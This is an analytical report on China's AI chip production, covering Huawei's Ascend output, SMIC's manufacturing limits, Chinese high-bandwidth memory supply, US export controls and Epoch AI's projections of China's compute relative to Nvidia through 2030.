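# China's AI hardware and what it means for AI timelines and compute governance

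## What is an AI chip made of, and who controls the supply?

China is building its own industry for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Chinese companies design these chips and Chinese factories make some of them, but China produces far fewer than the United States and its allies, and its chips are less powerful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. China does have abundant electricity, a huge manufacturing base and a government committed to self-sufficiency in chips. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022.

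How much this matters depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, such as automating AI research or most human work. If AI will reach that level in two years, the chips that exist now matter most. If it won't until the late 2030s, China has time to build chip factories.

The gap also matters for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development by controlling, setting conditions on or monitoring access to computing power ("compute"), which in practice means AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for governing chips rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need power-hungry sites that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people the chips, and the number of operations a chip performs can be measured as a proxy for what the resulting AI can do.

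### The parts and their makers

Engineers use "chip" to mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or the finished package, which holds several dies wired together. Nvidia's Blackwell, on the market since late 2024, is a package of two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, connected by a slab of silicon underneath.

The logic dies do the arithmetic. Most of the work in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains, and a logic die contains thousands of small units that multiply and add at the same time. These units are only useful if data reaches them in time, which has become harder with every generation. The same paper finds that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth,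 the rate at which memory can deliver data, took more than three years to double.

This is why chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the logic die. Nvidia began to use it in data-centre chips in 2016 and still puts cheaper, slower memory in most of its desktop products. The wires on a normal circuit board are too few and too long to carry so much data, so the logic dies and the HBM sit together on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of fine copper lines and no transistors.

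The interposer also helps designers get around a limit on die size. A lithography machine, which prints the circuits, can expose only about 850 mm² at a time, so no single logic die can be larger than that. To fit more silicon in one package, designers have to place several dies side by side and connect them, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

No single company does all of this. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mostly outside the United States, to manufacture them. The table compares Nvidia's suppliers with those available to Huawei in China, based on Epoch AI's account of the two supply chains.

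| Part or step | Nvidia's source | Huawei's source within China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, and the smaller XMC |
| Interposer and packaging | TSMC | Packaging firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian |
| Lithography | DUV and EUV machines | DUV machines only |

The right-hand column describes Huawei's future supply chain more than its past one. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Epoch AI expects Huawei to rely much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950, its 2026 flagship. China is already strong in packaging, since foreign chip companies have sent their assembly work to firms like JCET for decades. It is weaker in logic and memory, and its problems in logic begin with the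 machines in the last row.

### Printing fine circuits without the best machines

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" once referred to a length on the chip but are now closer to brand names, with smaller numbers for newer processes. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) gives an example. Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's most advanced node, N+3, which belongs to the 7 nm class. The lines in its lowest layer of wiring repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 36 nm in the processors Intel now ships on 18A. Intel's node is much newer, and its name stands for 1.8 nm. Ahmad and Wagner add that this one spacing is a cherry-picked number and that SMIC has not overtaken Intel.

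Transistor density is a fairer measure. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, a little above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a late member of the 7 nm family. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, uses TSMC's N3P, for which Epoch AI gives about 224 million, roughly twice N+3's density. Chips made on newer nodes also use less electricity for the same work. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, the strongest core of the Huawei processor draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design rather than the node.

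To print a layer, the machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches the pattern into the material underneath. An advanced chip needs dozens of these steps, each lined up with the ones before. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nm, which can draw much finer lines in a single exposure.

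ASML, a Dutch company, makes both kinds of machine and is the only maker of EUV machines, as the newsletter *China’s 5nm Without EUV* notes. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts ASML's 2025 targets at only 90 EUV machines a year, compared with 600 DUV machines. Export controls keep all EUV machines out of China.

SMIC therefore has to print its finest layers with DUV. A single exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart, which is the spacing in the middle wiring layers of N+3. One of the factory's two methods for printing much tighter patterns is to split the pattern between two masks, print and etch half of the lines, and then print the other half in the gaps. This works only if the second set lands within a few nanometres of its intended position.

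A chipmaker can also print lines at twice the spacing it wants, coat both sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each one. Repeating the process turns the two walls into four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting from a pattern that repeats every 128 nm and ending with one that repeats every 32 nm. The lowest wiring layer also appears to use fourfold patterning, while the next two, at 38 and 40 nm, appear to use twofold. On TSMC's N6, the lines in the lowest wiring layer repeat about every 40 nm, which is wide enough not to need fourfold patterning.

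Every additional exposure needs another mask and more machine time, keeps each wafer in the factory longer, and adds another chance of a misalignment that ruins the die, according to *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. But SemiWiki, an industry website, judges two DUV exposures to be much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and four to be cheaper than two EUV exposures. By its figures, four DUV passes also use slightly less energy than one EUV pass.

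Both claims can be right. A DUV exposure may well be cheap, but SMIC could still be worse off. A factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers when each wafer needs more passes through them, and cheap exposures don't help if the die doesn't work. Overall, Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 matches N6 on density but falls short on cost and process maturity.

### Why large dies are so hard to make

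The share of dies that work is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger. Suppose that n defects land at random on a wafer of area W. A die of area A covers the fraction A/W of the wafer, so it escapes all n of them with probability (1 − A/W)^n. When n is large this is very nearly

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

where the defect density is n/W, the number of defects per square millimetre.

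Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm². SMIC does not publish its yields, so the example assumes that 70% of these dies work. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 per mm², which is one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. An 800 mm² die from the same production line would have 2.08 defects on average, and the share of dies with no defects would be exp(−2.08), or about 0.12. A process with a respectable yield for phone processors would therefore produce defects in about seven out of eight of the largest AI dies.

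For comparison, Cerebras, an American company that makes wafer-sized AI processors, cites a reported density of about 0.001 defects per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. The formula gives the following yields for the two densities.

| Die area | Roughly the size of | 0.0026 defects per mm² | 0.001 defects per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 | 70% | 87% |
| 400 mm² | one logic die of the Ascend 950 | 35% | 67% |
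| 665 mm² | one logic die of the Ascend 910C | 18% | 51% |
| 800 mm² | the largest AI dies | 12% | 45% |

The gap between the two processes is modest on small dies, where 70% work with the weaker process and 87% with the stronger. At 800 mm², the stronger process produces more than three times the share of working dies. Cerebras counts 72 complete dies the size of the one in Nvidia's H100 (814 mm²) on a standard 300 mm wafer. About 32 of these would work at the lower defect density and about 9 at the higher.

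These figures are too pessimistic for large dies. First, real defects tend to cluster, so several land on the same die and leave its neighbours usable. Second, an AI chip has many identical cores (144 on the H100-like die in Cerebras's example), so a designer can plan for a few defective ones and have the factory switch them off, whereas the formula counts the whole die as scrap. Both corrections apply to TSMC as well as SMIC.

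Huawei used two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C but two of about 400 mm² in the 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. The factory can test dies individually and package only the good ones, so the yield in the table for 800 mm² of logic is 35% when it is split into two dies, compared with 12% for a single die.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), the chip teardown firm TechInsights accepted that SMIC can make phone processors on N+3, but expected low yields to rule the node out for the much larger dies of data-centre chips. That conclusion may be too strong for dies of 400 mm². A yield of 35% is expensive, but a company that cannot buy from TSMC might well accept it.

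### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips says little when one of them does several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak speed in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, and divides it by that of the H100, which is 1.979 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second). The Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS:

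1 / 1.979 ≈ 0.5 H100-equivalents

A million Ascend 950s would thus count as about half a million H100s. Epoch AI compares the older 910C's speed at 16 bits instead, because that chip has no FP8 mode.

The unit measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed, so it leaves out memory. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies, and both count as 0.5, but one moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the other moves 4. The second is far better at writing a chatbot's answers, because the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory repeatedly. How far Huawei appears to trail Nvidia can also depend on the measure. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the better version.

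Networking is missing too. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from one another. In Nvidia's current systems, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the 71 others in its rack but only 100 to chips outside the rack.

Software also affects how much work a chip does. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack, running at the same speed for each user, produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so H100-equivalents probably overstate what its chips can do in practice. The unit is still good enough for comparing totals that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, but it would be a poor guide to a twofold difference.

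### Who can refuse to sell

A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where American law does not normally apply, control most of the scarce steps. The United States reaches them through its foreign direct product rules, which claim jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export controls, greatly extended their reach in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Under that package, specified foreign chipmaking machines can fall under US rules if they contain any American chips at all, and so can HBM from foreign factories.

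The controls came in several rounds. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that it would require licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It also required licences for equipment going to any factory there that makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below or comparably advanced memory, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. On October 17, 2023, BIS changed the limits in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. It stopped testing the speed of a chip's links to other chips and added a limit on performance density, or computing performance for a given die area. Officials said the new limit would catch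 both Nvidia chips, Export Compliance Daily reported. The new rules also covered more types of equipment and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. On December 2, 2024, BIS added HBM, another 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 140 new names on its Entity List of restricted organisations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, would have gone furthest. It included a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, according to the law firm Steptoe in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it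 in the meantime. The older controls on China remained, though Washington has since licensed some sales of American AI chips to Chinese buyers.

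## How many AI chips can China make today?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, almost twice the 800,000 it made in 2025. It expects Nvidia to make about four times as many, 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, because the average Nvidia chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend to only 0.6. Huawei's total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6%.

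### What goes into the 1.5 million

Epoch AI calculates its total by adding up the memory Huawei can get from each source and matching it to a chip that can use it.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Older HBM from a foreign stockpile | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
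| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

The units and the total come from Epoch AI. The last column splits that total by counting each Ascend 950 as just over 0.5 H100-equivalents and assigning the remainder to the 910C, or about 0.8 per chip. The older 910C has the higher figure because it contains about two-thirds more logic silicon. By this split, the 510,000 chips with foreign memory provide about 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year.

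The largest row is Huawei's production target for the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei aims to make roughly 750,000 of these chips in 2026, with full-scale shipments only in the second half, and Epoch AI uses that number. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The match is some reassurance, but the 1.5 million figure is also Huawei's own expectation, not a count of finished chips.

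Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies and about 600,000 finished 910Cs for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That die count is much lower than what 1.5 million chips would require. Every chip in the table contains two logic dies, so 1.5 million chips need 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's maximum.

### The foreign stockpile

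Huawei relied in 2024 and 2025 on parts it had bought abroad in bulk. In 2024 it evaded US export controls and bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way, enough for about 1.45 million Ascend 910C chips. In September 2025, they expected Huawei to run out of these dies by mid-2026.

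The memory came mostly from Samsung, which had failed to win much HBM business from Western AI chip companies. The US announced HBM controls in early December 2024, but they didn't take full effect until December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total and that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between the announcement and December 31.

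Epoch AI works out how much of this remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Each stack holds 16 GB, so a 910C with 128 GB takes eight and its predecessor, the 910B, takes four. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails. The stacks used were therefore

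(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million

The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same packaging losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled HBM, leaving enough in the stockpile for that many more. Making the resulting total of 430,000 chips, shown in the table, would use up the stockpile.

Epoch AI admits that its smuggling estimate is little more than a guess. The estimate starts from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the normal level as smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues, who had publicised the scheme, believed it had stopped by September 2025 but thought other channels might exist. A year later, people in the industry told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers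 were relying more and more on the grey market and paying several times the normal price there, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

### Why CXMT can't yet replace it

CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory. Its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The company runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month.

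To turn DRAM into HBM, the manufacturer also has to make vertical copper connections through each die, grind the dies thin and bond them into a stack. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its DRAM lines to HBM. US controls cover some of the machines, but CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools, could still buy key ones from Japan and could use older bonding machines at lower speeds. They concluded that the conversion was inevitable but would come too late for Huawei's 2026 production. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, which is only about 9% of its DRAM capacity.

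CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue today, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story from October 2026. Its yields are only 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, so most of its chips are defective. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like HBM3, SK Hynix's previous generation.

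Stacking magnifies small differences in the quality of each layer. Suppose a stack has eight layers and fails if any layer fails. If each layer has a success rate of p, the stack yield is p⁸. A yield of 25% then corresponds to p = 0.84, and 70% to p = 0.96. On this simple model, CXMT would have to cut its failure rate per layer from 16% to 4% to match SK Hynix.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. Memory prices have soared, and the company reported a gross margin of almost 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. It can't sell the wafers it moves to HBM as ordinary DRAM at those prices, and most of the HBM would end up as scrap.

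### What China could make with its own HBM

Epoch AI gives a second figure for 2026, which is much lower than 4% because it covers only the computing power Huawei could produce with memory from CXMT and XMC. That excludes the 950PR, the stockpile and anything smuggled, leaving only the 240,000 950DTs in the third row of the table. They amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1/200 of Nvidia's output.

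Most of that gap comes from memory supply. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia buys 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's. After losses in stacking and packaging, Nvidia ends up with 73 times as much usable HBM. Its chips also do 2.7 times as much arithmetic for each gigabyte they carry, and

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the gap is 71 times, because the Ascend chips deliver slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's.

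The 1/200 figure also reflects the timing of CXMT's expansion. A company that goes from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during a year averages far less than its December rate. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so wafers that CXMT starts after July don't count towards 2026. Together, these two adjustments cut the estimate for Chinese HBM by three quarters.

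### Are there really 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM?

Even the low figure may be too high. As of late November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and HBM3E samples to several chip designers. Its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai was due to be ready at the end of the year, and its listing prospectus included no HBM project. XMC has been building a small HBM line since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there.

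The 950DT has four HBM stacks, so 240,000 chips contain 960,000 stacks. CXMT and XMC would have had to make that many working stacks, most of them in a few months, without the trade press noticing. This can't be ruled out, because Huawei does not say who makes its memory, and Tom's Hardware acknowledges that news of China's HBM progress comes largely from anonymous sources. But the sales data show no sign of it either. Counterpoint put SK Hynix at 50% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%, which adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

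Huawei's expected revenue also suggests a lower number. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. At the start of the year, a 950PR card cost roughly 60,000 yuan and a 910C board about 90,000, according to Reuters' sources. At those prices, the chips in the first two rows of the table would bring in 84 billion yuan, or a little over $12 billion. That would account for all the expected revenue and leave none for the 950DT. The comparison is rough, since Huawei may give discounts, keep some chips for itself, or not deliver chips made late in 2026 until 2027.

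Patel and colleagues had made a forecast similar to Epoch AI's, of about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The agreement is weak support because Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm.

So Huawei will probably finish fewer than 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM this year. This hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. Even if Huawei finished none with Chinese HBM, its output would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and its share from 3.8% to 3.3%. The 1/200 figure, however, depends entirely on these chips.

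### How Huawei designs around the shortage

Half of Huawei's planned chips for 2026 don't use HBM. When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip handles many tokens at once during prefill, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. Slow memory therefore delays prefill much less than it delays decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

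Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR, for prefill, uses slower memory, with the same 128 GB capacity as the older 910C but half the bandwidth. The 950DT, for decode and training, uses the scarce HBM. The release schedule also fits the HBM shortage. The 950PR came first, when CXMT had almost no HBM to offer, and Huawei announced the 950DT for the fourth quarter.

Sources disagree about what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and markets it as its own kind of HBM, and Tom's Hardware describes a card built on the chip as carrying 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. CXMT may also have designed a hybrid for Huawei. Epoch AI's view fits the rest of the evidence better, because ordinary HBM for 750,000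 chips would require the volume production that Tom's Hardware couldn't find.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale. Chinese buyers have been more willing to accept it, and the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by September.

Huawei has also moved to smaller logic dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a possible way for Huawei to offset SMIC's older process. The 950PR is now on sale, so SMIC's N+3 node can evidently produce data-centre chips, despite TechInsights' earlier doubts. Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knows how many dies SMIC discards.

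Neither change helps with decode, where demand for HBM keeps pushing prices up. The Standard reports that in September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (around $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Nvidia's much faster B300 costs not much more, at about $40,000 according to Epoch AI.

### Could SMIC make more?

Huawei could probably make several times as many chips if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, figures they consider conservative. They calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend dies and Huawei had enough HBM for them. They expected at most 300,000 if the only HBM came from CXMT.

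A rough calculation suggests that the 5 million figure is plausible. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. Sixty thousand wafers a month would yield 10 million working dies a year if 17% of the dies worked, which is close to the 18% that the yield formula gives for dies this large. But SMIC would have to stop making phone processors and turn away every other AI chip company.

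Huawei needs far less capacity than this in 2026. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table contain 2.14 million dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², and around 50 of them work if the yield is 35%, so Huawei needs about 3,600 wafers a month. The 910Cs would add about 5,000 a month if SMIC made all their dies, but some come from the TSMC stock. Together, these are about a seventh of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect.

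Other estimates of both yield and capacity are lower. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) put N+3 yields at around 20%, which would raise the requirement for the 950s to about 6,400 wafers a month. It also said that SMIC had little room to expand because imports of equipment and spare parts were limited, and that the switch to Chinese tools was making production less stable. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase 7 nm and 5 nm capacity fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. It expects total capacity at 22 nm and below to be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or somewhat more, in 2026, while Patel and colleagues give 60,000 for a narrower category.

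At 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield on N+3, Huawei's AI chips could take up more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity, leaving phone processors and other companies' AI chips to share the rest. So SMIC could well be a bottleneck for the industry even if HBM limits Huawei more. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design, which doesn't rule out a worse shortage of HBM.

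SMIC's published results aren't enough to determine how many AI chips China can make. The company can process the equivalent of 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 490,000 of the larger 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips. It ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. Lines at 7 nm and below make up perhaps a tenth of total capacity, so the company-wide average is little guide to how heavily they are used. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the growth in shipments mainly to chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

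New capacity also takes months to produce finished chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished processor, compared with around three at TSMC for similar nodes. About six of the eight months are spent making the die and two on packaging and assembly. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would yield finished chips in January 2027, so the lines it added over the summer can't contribute to the 2026 total.

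Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to have TSMC make its data-centre processors and networking chips, which frees wafers at SMIC for Ascend chips. Huawei is also building chip factories, though it is unclear who owns them.

### Cambricon and the smaller designers

Cambricon, a Beijing company whose largest customer is TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has the most ambitious plans after Huawei. It aimed to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, including up to 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Bloomberg reported the target and said that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies were usable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. JP Morgan's analysts expected 300,000 to 350,000 large chips, the website 3DTested reports. But they counted chips when a wafer enters production,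 which takes eight months, so many of those chips would only be ready in 2027.

TrendForce doubted the target from the start. Cambricon relies on SMIC's older N+2 node, as do Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Huawei. TrendForce warned that mass production of Cambricon's 690 chip might slip to the second half of 2026, and Cambricon had still not formally launched it by September.

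Cambricon's revenue also makes its goal of 500,000 chips look unlikely. It took in 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. If its chips sold for as much as Huawei's 950PR or 910C, that would be 55,000 to 100,000 chips in six months. It may have sold more if many were cheaper models, but it would still need to sell far more in the second half to reach its goal.

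The other designers are smaller. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan in the same six months, less than a third of Cambricon's. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000 chips, partly by giving up chips it had meant for its own use, according to one of Reuters's sources.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI computing output. If that share holds in 2026, Chinese designers will produce a total of around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5% of Nvidia's output. China's share of world production is even lower, because Google and AMD also make AI chips.

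## Can China close the chip gap in the 2030s?

Huawei will probably not close the gap by 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, it would reach just under 1 million in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. These estimates are uncertain, but even at the ends of their ranges most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much.

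Epoch AI's model ends in 2028, and Epoch offers only a rough calculation for 2030. For later years there are company roadmaps and expert guesses. The further ahead one looks, the more the answer depends on whether China can build its own EUV machines.

### More memory

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT should be able to afford this expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that it made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. It is building a factory in Hefei and another in Shanghai that will include HBM lines and should reach volume production in 2027. Together with a third planned in Beijing, these factories could double its total DRAM capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month.

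In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

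Two million wafers is a generous assumption. Other estimates put China's total at 1.4 million by the end of 2030, and CXMT's known projects account for less than half of that. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has a long-term target of about 500,000 wafers a month, but most of those would be flash rather than DRAM.

The comparison with 2028 also overstates Huawei's position. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. If it kept doubling, it would pass 400 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 3% to 4%, about the same as in 2026. Nvidia may not grow that fast, since it is short of HBM too. But even a hundredfold increase in what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM could leave its share unchanged.

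The optimistic case would also require a lot of logic dies. At the 35% yield assumed earlier, one wafer supplies enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, or about 12.5 H100-equivalents. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year would therefore take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, or 67,000 to 100,000 on a node that fits 20% more transistors in the same area. SMIC's reported expansion plan is for 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm, so Huawei might need nearly all of that capacity. Better chip designs could reduce the number of wafers needed.

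### Why more memory isn't enough

Nvidia's 197-fold lead in 2026 over what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM comes mostly from having 73 times as much usable HBM. By 2028, Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11, while Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises from 2.7 times to 9:

11 × 9 ≈ 99

Huawei's disadvantage in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its former size, but the total gap only halves. By then, Nvidia will have moved most of its production to newer chips, mainly the Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes this chip performs 38 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, more than nine times as much as the Ascend chip Huawei will be making in volume.

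Some of that ninefold advantage comes from Nvidia putting less memory in each chip. Early reports gave the Rubin Ultra 1 TB of HBM, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. A chip with a quarter of the memory does four times as much arithmetic per gigabyte without being any faster. Measured by memory bandwidth, the total gap in 2028 is only 32-fold. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC to use the same supply of HBM.

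Smuggling wouldn't change the result much. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy in China, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Better chips from the same process

Huawei plans to double the computing power of its AI chips with each generation. The table shows what this would mean in 4-bit arithmetic. The figures for the Ascend 960 and 970 start from the 950's 2 PFLOPS and double with each generation, and those for the Ascend 980 and Rubin Ultra are Epoch AI's assumptions.

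| Year | Huawei's new chip | PFLOPS | Nvidia's newest chip | PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | 2 | Rubin | 35 |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | 4 | Rubin | 35 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | 8 | Rubin Ultra, then Feynman | 38 for Rubin Ultra |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | 16 | Feynman | Unknown |
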